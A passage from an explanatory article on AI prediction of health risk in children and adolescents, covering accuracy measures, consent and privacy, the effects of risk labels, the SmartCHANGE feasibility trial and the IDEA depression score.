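# AI prediction of health risk in children and adolescents: feedback, consent, privacy and the effects of risk labels

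## Predicting a child's future illness and telling the family

Health risk prediction means estimating how likely a healthy person is to develop a particular illness within a stated time. Doctors use it for adults, for instance when they prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Researchers now build similar tools for children and adolescents, covering illnesses such as heart disease, diabetes and depression. Some turn the estimate into a personal message to the child, a parent or a clinician.

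Each tool contains a risk prediction model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses current facts about a person to estimate the probability of a specific illness within a set time. For the older statistical models, a statistician picks a set of factors and fits an equation that mostly adds up their effects. Machine learning finds patterns in past records with fewer instructions, including cases where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, Bowe, Lightbody and colleagues (2022), in *Big data, machine learning, and population health*, report that the combination of brain injury after premature birth and a deprived home is associated with a lower childhood IQ than either alone. They also warn that machine learning does not always predict better than the older equations, and they want researchers to try both and report the results of each.

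### From a child's data to a message

In a hypothetical case, a school nurse records a twelve-year-old girl's height, weight and blood pressure, and her mother fills in a questionnaire about diabetes in the family. From these entries, a model estimates a 12% probability that the girl will develop type 2 diabetes by the age of forty. The clinic's software labels her "high risk" because the estimate is above its 10% cut-off. That evening, her mother receives a phone message recommending more exercise and a blood test.

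People made most of the choices in that chain long before the nurse met her. Researchers chose which illness to predict, how many years ahead to look and which past records to train the model on. Those records have gaps. Bowe and colleagues point out that healthcare data describe the children who attend for care, who are not always the children who need it. Homeless families seldom appear in long-running studies.

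Someone also chose the 10% threshold, the score above which a child counts as high risk. Data alone cannot determine it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it has to be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of missing someone who will fall ill against the harm of intervening on someone who will not. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. Their example is a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour, for which clinicians from different countries put reasonable thresholds between 5% and 40%. If thresholds for children varied that much, the girl with a 12% risk could count as high risk in one town and low risk in the next.

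Designers or clinicians then decide whether the family sees a number, a colour or a risk label, and what advice goes with it. A risk label is a category, such as "high risk", that is attached to a child and known to the child or others. Personalised feedback is any message, score, goal or recommendation made for one child from that child's own data. Whoever runs the tool decides who receives this feedback, within the limits of consent law.

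### Measuring how often a model is right

Discrimination and calibration measure the quality of a model's predicted probabilities. Discrimination is how well the model ranks children by risk. The AUC, also called the C-statistic, measures this as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who will fall ill than to a randomly chosen child who will not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 children given a 10% risk fall ill.

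A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. The ovarian tumour model had an AUC of 0.91 when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 new patients, yet those patients had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but the twelve-year-old's 12% would become 0.12% and her mother would get no message. No AUC threshold makes a model useful either, because the AUC does not measure how much harm a mistake does.

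Once a threshold exists, three more measures follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of children who will fall ill whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of children who will stay well whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged children who do develop the illness, or true positives divided by all flagged.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a test classifies children who later become ill and children who don't, but nobody knows on the day of the test which group a child will be in. A parent told that their child is at "high risk" needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the proportion of children flagged as high risk who go on to develop the illness.

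Suppose the clinic runs its model on 1,000 children, of whom 50 will fall ill, and suppose sensitivity is 70% and specificity 80%.

| | Will fall ill | Will stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 35 ÷ 225, or about 16%. Roughly five of every six warnings go to the family of a child who would have stayed well. The invented figures do not make the technology look worse than it is. Bowe and colleagues review published models with similar accuracy. One that predicts low IQ at age six in a Brazilian birth cohort had a sensitivity of 70.3% and a specificity of 68%, and one that predicts poor school readiness at age three in Britain had 72% and 74%.

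PPV also depends heavily on how common the illness is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would rise to 47% if 200 of the 1,000 children fell ill, and drop to about 3% if only 10 did. Accuracy, the share of children whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here. The model in the table is right about 795 children, but a rule that called every child low risk would be right about 950 while missing every child who falls ill.

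The effect of telling a family the result depends on which cell of the table the child is in, and on whether the result is actionable, meaning that someone can do something to lower the risk or the harm. The 35 correctly flagged children stand to gain the most if prevention works. If it doesn't, they and their parents only start worrying earlier. The 190 wrongly flagged children go through extra tests, their parents become anxious, and the children may come to see themselves differently. A few may still benefit, since exercise is good even for children who were never going to develop diabetes. The 15 missed children may be falsely reassured, and a parent who has seen "low risk" may be slower to act on the first symptoms. In the interviews for *'It is just a prediction; it's, like, not fact'* (2026), young people raised a similar worry about a low score reaching someone who is already struggling.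 The remaining 760 children get some justified reassurance but give up some personal data.

All 225 flagged families receive the same message, and nobody can tell at that point which 35 predictions are correct and which 190 are false alarms. There are 5.4 false alarms for each correct prediction. The clinic's threshold meant it was willing to accept nine, so by its own standard the predictions do more good than harm. The same list would do more harm than good at a clinic willing to accept only four.

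### What is different about minors

A model built for adults will not simply transfer to children. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (2025) stresses that organs and brains change with age, and that a premature baby and a sixteen-year-old differ enormously even though both count as children. Predictions that span decades are also hard to check. To directly test a prediction about a twelve-year-old's heart at fifty, researchers need people who were measured at twelve and followed to fifty, and those people grew up with different food and medicine than today's children, and without smartphones.

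Children become more able to make their own decisions during the years a prediction covers. A four-year-old can't weigh a probability, but a sixteen-year-old may do it as well as her parents. Until then, the parents usually supply the data, agree to the test, read the result and decide how much to tell the child. The record remains after the child has grown up. *Reimagining paediatric care* (2026) notes that AI systems often rely on datasets that may follow a person through childhood and adolescence, and that researchers may be unable to reach the person later to ask for consent again. In mental health, *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (2026) lists employers and insurers among those who might misuse such data.

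When parents and children share a decision, medicine and research distinguish parental permission, a parent's legal agreement on the child's behalf, from assent, the child's own agreement, which may lack legal force. US federal research rules (eCFR, *§ 46.402 Definitions*) require assent to be affirmative, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The American Academy of Pediatrics' technical report *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016) gives the child's opinion more weight as the child matures, in both clinical practice and research.

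The right not to know is a person's claim not to be given information about their own future health. *Running in the FAMILY* (2024), which sets out a research project on mental illness that passes from parents to children, names it as an issue for the offspring, since a parent's diagnosis already reveals something about them. Jansen, Mulder and Boekhold (2025), in *Presymptomatic Screening for Risks to Children's Mental Health*, describe the conflict that can arise when parents claim a right to know their child's susceptibilities and the child has a claim not to know them. The right is also awkward to exercise, because asking a ten-year-old whether she wants her result tells her that there is one.

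Philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" underlies much of this. The right is a claim that others should not close off choices a child could make as an adult. Feinberg noticed that some adult rights can be violated before a child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot exercise a right to walk down the pavement, but cutting off the baby's legs would already violate it. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which adults hold for the child, and wrote that the child's options should be "kept open until he is a fully formed self-determining adult".

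Writers on medical ethics often cite the child's right to an open future as if Feinberg had proved it, for instance when discussing whether to test children for late-onset genetic disease. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum (2014) argues that he did not. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs cannot show that future options carry rights of their own, because the act violates the baby's present right to bodily integrity. Millum also rejects the argument from autonomy, because respecting autonomy means respecting an autonomous person's present decisions, and a small child has made no such decisions. He adds that a right to as many options as possible would be too demanding for parents, while a right to a reasonable range of options does not specify which ones count. In *No right to an open future*, Millum goes further and argues that the child's interests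 or other, uncontroversial rights can justify whatever is sound in such claims.

Health prediction supports at least part of that complaint. A family can't unlearn a risk, so telling an eight-year-old about a disease of middle age removes their choice, as an adult, not to know. But if prevention works only in childhood, withholding the prediction means they may lose the chance to avoid the disease. The principle "keep the future open" does not settle which loss matters more. That depends on how well prevention works and how much of a burden the knowledge is.

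### When to predict, when to tell, and where

"Early prediction" can refer to three decisions that are easily confused: what age to predict at, how soon to tell anyone, and what setting to do it in.

An early prediction leaves more time for prevention, but also more time for circumstances to change the outcome. *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* (2026) reports on Dutch focus groups with 18 parents, all of whom had had a baby in intensive care. The parents liked the idea of a model that warns of an infection within hours, but they expected forecasts of disability years later to be less accurate because so much depends on upbringing, surroundings and support.

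A hospital that predicts a child's illness at birth could tell the parents at once, wait until something can be done, or wait until the child can take part in the decision. Parents who were told at once that their newborn had a late-onset form of Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder, valued the early diagnosis but also grieved over it, according to *Preferences, attitudes and views regarding genetic newborn screening (gNBS) for rare diseases* (2026). Doctors call these healthy children "waitlist" patients because nobody knows when or whether symptoms will come. One Dutch parent called this state "a living loss", and some in the Dutch groups preferred not to receive long-term predictions. Others would accept them if the result led to a timely decision, or if professionals stayed involved to explain the numbers and help with the early signs.

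The same result can arrive in a clinic, at school or on a phone at home, and the setting changes who else learns of it. In *Data sharing in the age of predictive psychiatry*, Pavarini, Yosifova and colleagues (2022) asked 80 British pupils aged 16 to 18 about sharing social media data for early detection of mental health problems. While 67% were willing to share it with the health system, only 30% would share it with their school. A minority feared that staff would see or treat them differently.

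### Early help and self-fulfilling labels

The case for early prediction is that routine checks often catch developmental delay late or miss it. Many countries check whether toddlers reach milestones such as first words on time, but a child who fails the check is already behind, and the families most at risk are the least likely to attend. Bowe and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than half of children with developmental delay are identified before they start school. Most of the known risk factors, such as birth weight, prematurity and the parents' education, can be recorded around the time of birth, when nearly every mother sees a health professional and the child's brain is most open to change.

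Early help can work, and in one trial the benefits lasted into adulthood. The Abecedarian Study, which began in 1972, enrolled 111 infants selected using a risk index that included family income and parental education. Researchers randomly assigned 57 of them to an intensive preschool programme, which they attended five days a week for 50 weeks of the year, starting at an average age of 4.4 months. These children had higher IQ scores than the comparison group at three and at 21, and by 21 they had also completed more years of education. In a later trial with infants who showed very early signs of autism, help from around the first birthday lowered the odds of an autism classification at three.

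This is strong evidence that the programme helps children, but weaker evidence for the value of predicting their risk. A simple index was enough to find the Abecedarian children, so the trial does not show that machine learning would add anything. The trial also could not measure the effect of being identified as at risk, because the index had identified the children in both groups.

The main worry on the other side is that a risk label may itself worsen a child's results. If a parent hears that a child is at risk of learning poorly, the parent and teachers may expect less of her, and she may come to think of herself as slow, practise less and do worse. Bowe and colleagues favour early identification but take this danger seriously, especially for wrongly flagged children, who may be harmed by the label and are unlikely to benefit from the help. They add that a label based largely on poverty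 can shift the blame for a social failure onto a family. One of the Dutch parents said that a 70% chance of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) might change how they looked at their child. In the British study *Detection of risk for future depression among adolescents*, respondents feared that an "at-risk" label would make teenagers fatalistic, and that the tool would identify young people when no service had a place for them.

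A label that comes true in this way is hard to detect, because the model's accuracy does not fall. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this mathematically. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy takes treatment away from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's discrimination (how well it separates patients who die sooner from those who live longer) is as good as before or better.

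A school could repeat the mistake by giving its few tutoring places to the pupils with the best predicted results. If it gave them to the pupils at highest risk of failing instead, and the tutoring worked, some of them would pass and the model would look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the simple setting they study, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it has not changed any outcomes, so it was no use for deciding treatment.

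Their proof concerns treatment, and expectations at home or in a classroom are harder to put into an equation, but anyone judging a children's risk tool faces the same difficulty. If most flagged children fall ill, the prediction may have been accurate from the start, or telling the families may have helped make it come true. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to compare families who were told with similar families who were not.

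## The SmartCHANGE trial of heart and diabetes risk prediction

SmartCHANGE is an EU-funded research project that estimates a child's risk of heart disease and diabetes in later life, then tries to lower it with a phone app and help from a health professional. Its trial compares children who get these tools with children who get ordinary care. The project started in May 2023. Its original plan covered ages 5 to 19, according to *AI-based health risk prediction models for the young*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

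Jordan, Reščič and colleagues (2024), in *SmartCHANGE Risk Prediction Tool*, argue that the risk calculators doctors use for adults come too late, because people form their eating and exercise habits when they are young. They also doubt that adults notice which children need help. They report that only 35% of British doctors know of the official recommendations on physical activity, and that more than 80% of parents of inactive children wrongly believe their child is active enough.

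### From a child's measurements to a risk at 65

Ideally, the model would learn from people followed from childhood until some of them fell ill. The original plan mentioned 15 datasets that would include cases of disease, but Jordan and colleagues write that no available dataset tracks risk factors from childhood to the ages at which these diseases usually appear. The project therefore split the prediction into two steps. A neural network, a machine-learning model made of layers of simple calculations, forecasts the child's weight, blood pressure and other risk factors in adulthood. Existing calculators for adults then turn those forecasts into a probability of disease.

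Reščič, Jordan and colleagues describe the current version in *SmartCHANGE Risk Prediction Tool*, an October 2025 paper with the same main title. This version uses seven datasets, none of which contains every variable the calculators need. The datasets also differ greatly in size and in the ages they cover. In the 2024 version, Slovenia's school fitness programme supplied records on 280,165 children, but with only 13 variables and no data after age 20. A Finnish heart study covered ages 0 to 60 but had only 3,596 participants.

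Before merging such records, the researchers had to decide which measurements to treat as equivalent. Belgian children had done a vertical jump and Slovenian children a standing long jump. Jordan and colleagues converted both results to z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and treated equal z-scores on the two jumps as equal performance.

Where a dataset lacks a variable, the team generates a synthetic value, estimated from the variables the dataset does contain. For example, none of the project's datasets had all the facts needed for a diet score. Reščič and colleagues took a separate dataset that did, fitted an equation linking the score to facts recorded in both sources, and used it to estimate scores for the project's participants. For other variables, they tried three methods and kept whichever made the smallest errors. Once the estimates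 for a variable were accurate enough, they treated them as real data in the next round and used them to help fill further gaps.

The team trained the forecasting network on the completed records by pairing each person's measurements at a younger age with those at an older age. For example, someone measured at 8, 15 and 40 supplies the pairs 8 to 40 and 15 to 40. The network receives the person's sex, both ages and the risk factors at the younger age, and it forecasts all the risk factors at the older age together. It covers starting ages from 6 to 18 and target ages from 18 to 55. The researchers put all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set, so that training on someone's records could not inflate the network's test score.

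The forecasts then go into two calculators. The Healthy Heart Score uses age, smoking, body mass index (BMI), exercise, diet and alcohol to estimate the 20-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Test2Prevent estimates the ten-year risk of diabetes. The team switched from the two calculators used in the 2024 version because the new pair takes account of diet and exercise, which a family can change.

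At first the researchers ran both calculators on the forecast for age 55, but the heart result covered the years to 75 and the diabetes result the years to 65. They now report cumulative risk to 65 for both. One method combines the risks from consecutive periods. Suppose a girl's forecasts give her a 2% risk of heart disease between 25 and 45 and, if she is still well, a 10% risk between 45 and 65. Her chance of staying well throughout is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, so her cumulative risk is 11.8%. The team also tested a version with overlapping periods, which averages the rates of illness implied by the calculator's results for the years that the periods share.

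### How accurate the forecasts are

Reščič and colleagues measure error with the root relative squared error (RRSE), which compares the model with a baseline that predicts the same average value for everyone:

RRSE = √( Σ(predicted − actual)² ÷ Σ(average − actual)² )

A perfect model has an RRSE of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an RRSE of 1. Subtracting the squared RRSE from 1 gives the share of variance explained, or how much of the difference between people the model accounts for. For the forecasts, this is 1 − 0.829², or about 31%.

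| What the model does | Mean RRSE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in missing values | 0.795 | 37% |
| Forecasts adult risk factors | 0.829 | 31% |
| Does both in one unified network | 0.907 | 18% |

The forecasts therefore leave more than two-thirds of the variation in adult risk factors unexplained. If systolic blood pressure at age 50 had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, guessing the average for everybody would typically give an error of 15 mmHg, compared with about 12.4 mmHg for a forecast with an RRSE of 0.829. That is a small improvement for a decision about a single child.

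Even 31% is probably too high. The 0.829 is an average over many risk factors, and if some are easier to forecast than others, averaging their explained variances gives a lower figure. The network is also given each person's sex and target age. If the baseline is a single average for everyone, part of the 31% comes from differences such as men being taller than women, rather than from the child's own measurements.

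The more sophisticated method, the unified network, did worse. It fills gaps in the data and forecasts in a single system so that each task can inform the other, but it explains only about 18% of the variance. Jordan and colleagues also found in 2024 that a simpler method was more accurate. Their neural networks' predictions of weight at age 55 were off by 13.6 kg on average, compared with 10.6 kg for predictions that assumed everyone keeps the same z-score from adolescence onwards.

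The 2024 networks' blood pressure forecasts for age 55 were off by only 2.4 mmHg. That is hard to believe for a forecast that starts at age 14, since a person's readings can differ by more than that within a morning. Jordan and colleagues do not say whether they tested only against real measurements or also against values their own models had filled in, which would be much easier to predict. The team tested the 2025 version only against real data, so its figures are more trustworthy, though they are worse.

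Errors also build up from one step to the next. When the network trains on estimated diet scores, it learns the link between childhood diet and adult health less accurately. The 0.829 already reflects that error, because the test used real data, but it does not include the errors of the two calculators. *Application of a Lifestyle-Based Score to Predict Cardiovascular Risk in African Americans* reports that the Healthy Heart Score was derived from 61,025 women and 34,478 men in two American studies of nurses and other health professionals, most of them white. SmartCHANGE applies the score to the forecast middle age of children in Slovenia or Taiwan, where a child who is ten in 2026 will turn 65 in 2081.

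Giving the calculator a single forecast can also misstate the risk when the outcome is very uncertain. Suppose a boy has an even chance of a BMI of 22 or 34 at the age of 50, so the network forecasts 28. If the calculator gives a risk of 5% at 22, 8% at 28 and 20% at 34, his actual risk is 12.5%, the average of 5% and 20%, but the system reports 8%. Reščič and colleagues describe no correction for this. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the team has extended the models to indicate how certain their forecasts are, which would at least let a professional see that a forecast could be far off.

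Nobody has yet checked a child's SmartCHANGE prediction against actual disease. The published tests compare forecast risk factors with measured ones and don't count heart attacks or cases of diabetes, so the system has no known AUC, calibration or positive predictive value for the illnesses it is supposed to predict. In its report to the EU for the period up to October 2024, the project described its method as "somewhat rough around the edges" but capable of predicting children's long-term risk. So far it has shown that the method can calculate such a risk, but not that the risk is correct. A partial check looks possible because the oldest participants in the Finnish study are now about 60. Researchers could leave some of them out of training, run the system on their childhood measurements and count who fell ill, though a study of that size would contain few cases.

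### Showing what would lower the risk

The software for health professionals also suggests ways to lower a child's risk, using counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the child's profile that would give a different result. For a child with a high predicted risk of diabetes, the software looks for the smallest realistic set of changes, such as more exercise and a better diet, that would lower the prediction. It first learns which values tend to occur together in real children, so that it does not recommend a profile that no child has.

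A slide in Jurak (2026), *Odprta znanost nasproti varstvu občutljivih osebnih podatkov*, a Slovenian presentation on open science and sensitive data, gives an idea of the display. It shows predicted risks of 13.28%, 12.14% and 11.32% beside values for blood pressure and daily minutes of exercise. Two decimal places are far too many for a system with errors this large. The highest and lowest risks differ by about two percentage points, which would mean about two fewer cases among 100 children if the figures were right.

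Professionals could also mistake a counterfactual for the effect of changing a child's behaviour. It describes how the prediction would change if the child's data were different, but her health may not change in the same way if she behaves differently. The model learned from records in which active children also differed from inactive ones in other ways, such as family income. If higher income explains part of the active children's better health, persuading a poor child to exercise more will lower her risk by less than the model predicts. Only an experiment that changes children's behaviour can measure the real effect. CORDIS also reports that counterfactuals can be hard to understand, and the team built a visual tool to help professionals read them.

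### Training on data that stay at home

The children's records belong to institutions in several countries, and privacy rules restrict what those institutions can send each other. The project therefore uses federated learning, in which the records stay at each institution. The institution trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting adjustments, called gradients. The adjustments from all the institutions are combined to improve the model, which goes back to each of them for another round of training.

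The gradients can still leak information. A very simple model might predict a girl's blood pressure by multiplying her height, weight and age each by a number, then adding the results and a constant. If a clinic updates this model on her record alone, the adjustment to each number is proportional to the prediction error times the matching measurement, and the adjustment to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Anyone who sees these adjustments can recover her exact measurements by dividing the adjustment to each number by the adjustment to the constant. Combining the adjustments for hundreds of children makes this much harder, but not impossible.

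Reščič and colleagues reduce the danger by splitting the gradients into fragments and spreading the work of combining them, so that no single party sees everything. They also group institutions whose children are similar and train a separate model for each group. To find these groups, each institution shares a short statistical description of its data, with random noise added so that the description would look almost the same if any one child's data were removed. The paper does not measure how much leakage remains.

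Federated learning protects the records during training, but project members also plan to pool the trial data from each country for analysis. According to the trial protocol in *Study initiation package* (Tamellin, Asunta and colleagues, 2024), they plan to anonymise the data and obtain the participants' explicit consent. The project has also produced a legal analysis, *SELP Compliance Framework* (Sabbadini, Quinn and colleagues, 2024).

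### What the family hears, and when

Each child in the group that uses the tools first wears a wrist activity tracker for a week, while the family or the adolescent installs an app called HappyPlant. The tracker records exercise and sleep, and the family enters diet and screen time. The system then calculates the child's risk level. If the risk is medium or high, the app sends a message advising the family to see a health professional. If the risk is low, the app encourages them to carry on alone.

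At the visit, the professional opens a separate web application that shows the details: the risk on a gauge coloured green, yellow or red, the habits that contribute most to it, and the counterfactuals. The professional and the child, sometimes with the parents, then choose one behaviour to work on and set goals for the next four months. Tamellin and colleagues want this conversation to use techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The app gives priority to the chosen behaviour while still promoting other healthy habits. The child returns after about four months to review the goals and again at six to nine months for a final assessment. Between visits, the professional can follow the child's progress and send messages through the app.

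Families who join through a school, as in Slovenia and the Netherlands, follow that route. In Portugal, children join at a regular check-up, and the professional collects the data and calculates the risk on the spot. Finland uses both routes.

The referral message doesn't state a risk level, but only children at medium or high risk get it, so any family that knows how the app works can infer that their child is in one of those groups. They can't tell which, and may have to wait for an appointment to find out. A family that gets no such message can conclude that the child is at low risk, which may be false reassurance. In Finland and the Netherlands the app is designed for adolescents themselves, so an eleven-year-old may be the first to read the message, with no adult there to explain it.

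In Portugal, children first meet a professional who can answer questions, but the offer of support still reveals their risk label because only those at medium or high risk receive it. If the project invited every child to one visit, the invitation would no longer reveal a child's risk. This would take up professionals' time in most places, though less in Finland, where all pupils in grades 5 and 8 already have a thorough health check.

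The protocol also does not specify the probabilities that separate green, yellow and red, so nobody outside the project can work out how many children will receive the message or how many false alarms the designers are willing to accept. Nor does it specify whether the professional should show the gauge to the child. One professional could tell a ten-year-old that she is "in the red" while another only asks whether she would like to walk to school, and both would be following the protocol.

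Teenagers in Finland and the Netherlands who helped to design the app were unwilling to share their data with parents or health professionals, though the Dutch teenagers were more open to sharing some information with others. *A new framework for utilising participatory methods*, an Arena Pro article from Jamk, the Finnish university that runs the trial there, describes their workshops. The teenagers photographed things that helped or harmed their health and invented typical teenagers with typical problems. Those in Finland also pitched app ideas to each other.

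That is awkward for a system whose app sends data to a professional's dashboard. Partly in response, the project lets families and adolescents who join through schools refuse professional support after the message. However, Jurak says the apps give access to the child, the parent and an authorised doctor. This restriction keeps strangers out but does little to help a fourteen-year-old who doesn't want her mother to see her sleep and screen time.

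The teenagers also cared more about sleep and mental health than about exercise, and the health professionals chose mood disorders and psychological distress as the main problem among adolescents. The SmartCHANGE team had already decided to predict heart disease and diabetes. The app does include sleep and mindfulness, and the teenagers felt the developers had taken their suggestions seriously, but those suggestions influenced the app's design and not what the model predicts.

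### Why the app shows a plant

In HappyPlant, the child or family looks after a digital plant that grows when they meet the daily and weekly goals they have chosen. Fully grown plants go into a garden, where they can count towards real rewards that parents set. The version for teenagers has a social area called the Park, where friends can share achievements and work on goals together. The app does not show a risk figure.

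According to Reščič and colleagues, both earlier evidence and the design workshops indicate that telling adolescents and families about a risk is not enough to change their behaviour for long. The project's review of research, which CORDIS summarises, led the team to design for personal motivation, positive feedback, free choice, enjoyment and contact with others, none of which a ten-year-old gets from a number such as 13.28%. In Science|Business' *Studies seek to promote healthier lifestyle in youth* (2025), an article that the project supported, a principal researcher at Jamk said that the team talks to children and families less about future risk and more about healthy choices now and the good habits they already have.

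Results in adults support starting with young people, but they also raise doubts about whether risk scoring prevents disease. Tamellin and colleagues write in the protocol that, on the little evidence available, risk scoring in the general population has been "largely unsuccessful" at preventing cardiovascular and metabolic disease. They suggest that it came too late, since most calculators are for people over 35 or 40, whose habits have already formed. Children might respond better because their habits are still developing.

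That is possible, but another plausible explanation for the adult results is that knowing a risk does little to change what people eat or how much they move. If so, starting younger could be even less effective, because a heart attack at 60 is more remote to a child of ten than to an adult of 45. The designers have largely accepted this second explanation by keeping the risk figure out of the app.

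Everyone could use the plant without the prediction, so the prediction has to be useful in other ways, by identifying which children need a professional and which habit to work on first. The protocol cites data showing that fewer than 5% of European eleven-year-olds have a perfectly healthy lifestyle, so almost any child could benefit from the goals. Professional time does need to be rationed, but health services already do this with simpler tools. Slovenian doctors use BMI, waist size, blood pressure and family circumstances, and in the Amsterdam area a questionnaire sorts pupils into green, yellow and red.

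Gregor Jurak, who leads the team behind Slovenia's fitness records, told Science|Business that some young people have a high BMI for genetic reasons but are fit and healthy, and that the new tool can find children at risk whom BMI misses. This is a reasonable hope, particularly for unfit children of normal weight, but confirming it would require evidence that the children whom the model flags and BMI misses do fall ill more often.

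### What the trial can find out

The protocol plans for about 500 children in five countries, with 50 using the tools and 50 receiving ordinary care at each site. Portugal and Slovenia are recruiting children aged 6 to 10, while Finland and the Netherlands are recruiting adolescents aged 11 to 14. Taiwan was going to recruit the same ages as Portugal, but it now recruits ages 13 to 14, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *AI-based long-term health risk evaluation for driving behaviour change strategies* (2024). Children in the ordinary-care group also get an activity tracker.

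This is a feasibility trial, which tests whether a larger study would be practical, so 500 children are plenty. Its main outcomes are whether families and professionals accept the tools, how much they use them and how well the tools fit into normal work. The researchers will assess these through interviews, focus groups and records of app use. They will also interview professionals about whether they understand the model's explanations and can spot misleading results.

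The trial can provide much less evidence about whether the tools improve health. The researchers assign health professionals to the two groups without randomisation, and each child joins their professional's group. Finland has only three school nurses in each group, so one unusually good nurse alone could produce a difference. Families who choose to install a health app may also be more motivated than most. Tamellin and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not designed to establish effectiveness and intend it to inform a full trial.

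Even a clear difference between the groups would not show the value of the prediction, because children who get the tools receive a risk estimate, an app, goals and extra attention from a professional together. To isolate the prediction, researchers would have to give both groups the app and the visits but use the model in only one. Such a trial would also show whether the referral message helps or harms.

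Another weakness of the main health measure is that it is the change in risk that SmartCHANGE itself calculates. A child who reports eating more vegetables will get a lower score from a formula that includes vegetables, even if she did not eat them or the formula predicts her risk poorly. The trial also measures blood pressure, BMI and resting heart rate, which are better evidence because they do not depend on the model. But these measurements also change as children grow, so the researchers will need to compare any changes with those in the ordinary-care group.

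None of the listed outcomes measures psychological harm. The researchers will not use a questionnaire on anxiety, body image or disordered eating before and after the children learn their risk level, though programmes that send parents letters about their child's weight have raised similar concerns. The protocol mentions only data privacy as a possible risk to participants. The trial could still reveal distress, because the interviews ask about negative effects on other parts of life and some participants will draw or write about their feelings. But a child who has started skipping meals may not mention it in a focus group, and without the same measurements in the other group, nobody could tell whether the tool was the cause.

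Researchers could obtain the missing measurements fairly easily in Finland, where children in both groups already have a regular school health check that covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders. With the families' permission, they could compare the results of children who received a referral message with those of similar children in the ordinary-care group, whose risk they could calculate without telling anyone.

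### Delays and the wait for results

The trial is running late. Slovenia began pilot testing in May 2025, and the main study was supposed to fit into the school year that ended in June 2026. A September 2025 version of the ISRCTN registration still listed 30 June 2026 as the end date and April 2027 as the target publication date. By then the project had already moved the enrolment deadline from September to December 2025.

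As of the version of 8 July 2026, the trial was still recruiting, and had extended enrolment again to 31 July and moved its end date to 31 December 2026. Part of the delay came from waiting for ethics approval. The Taiwanese committee approved the trial in October 2025, and the Dutch committee only on 26 March 2026, when most of the planned school year had passed.

The July record contains no results, and neither does the list of publications in CORDIS's *AI-based long-term health risk evaluation for driving behaviour change strategies*. The new dates also leave too little time for some children to finish the programme, which lasts at least six months. A child who joined on the last day of July 2026 could not finish before the end of January 2027, a month after the trial is due to close.

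## The IDEA score for depression in adolescence

The Identifying Depression Early in Adolescence Risk Score (IDEA-RS) uses a teenager's answers about 11 facts to estimate their probability of depression about three years later. An international research group developed it largely for poorer countries, where few young people ever see a mental health professional. The tool is much simpler than SmartCHANGE, and researchers have compared its predictions with later illness, which nobody can yet do for SmartCHANGE.

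The score uses the adolescent's sex, skin colour and how often they meet friends. It also uses whether they have repeated a school year, tried alcohol, tobacco or other drugs, run away from home, or been in a fight in which someone got hurt. Adolescents rate their relationship with their mother, their relationship with their father, and the relationship between their parents from "great" to "bad". The remaining predictor is abuse or neglect at any time in the child's life. One positive answer counts as "probable" maltreatment and two or more as "severe". *Assessing a prediction model for depression risk using an early adolescent sample* (Xu, MacSweeney and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original questions.

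The IDEA score deliberately leaves out current symptoms and family history. Teenagers often don't know their relatives' psychiatric history, and where services are scarce, those relatives may never have been diagnosed. A few symptoms at 15 may also be the start of depression, so a model that uses them may partly be detecting the illness rather than predicting it.

### An equation that can be checked by hand

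*Identifying Adolescents at Risk for Depression* (Rocha, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) developed the score from a study that enrolled all 5,249 children born in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 1993. It used data from 2,192 of them who had no sign of current or past depression at 15. At 18 or 19, psychologists interviewed them about the previous two weeks and found depression in 69 (3.1%).

The equation is a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights:

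log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of depression, each x is an answer and each b is the weight for that answer. Each answer multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For example, using invented weights, suppose a girl starts with odds of 1 to 99, a 1% risk. If severe maltreatment triples the odds and a bad relationship with her father doubles them, her odds become 6 to 99, a risk of 5.7%. Anyone with the list of weights can repeat this calculation and see what each answer contributed, which is not possible with SmartCHANGE's neural network. According to Xu and colleagues, the real score also includes interactions, where one answer changes the weight of another.

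The weights, like SmartCHANGE's counterfactuals, do not measure causes. Rocha and colleagues warn that a predictor may reflect factors the study did not record.

With 69 cases and 11 predictors, there were only about six cases for each predictor. An equation fitted to so few cases tends to pick up accidents of that particular sample, a problem called overfitting. Rocha and colleagues therefore used penalised logistic regression, which looks for the weights that maximise

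fit to the data − λ × (sum of the squared weights)

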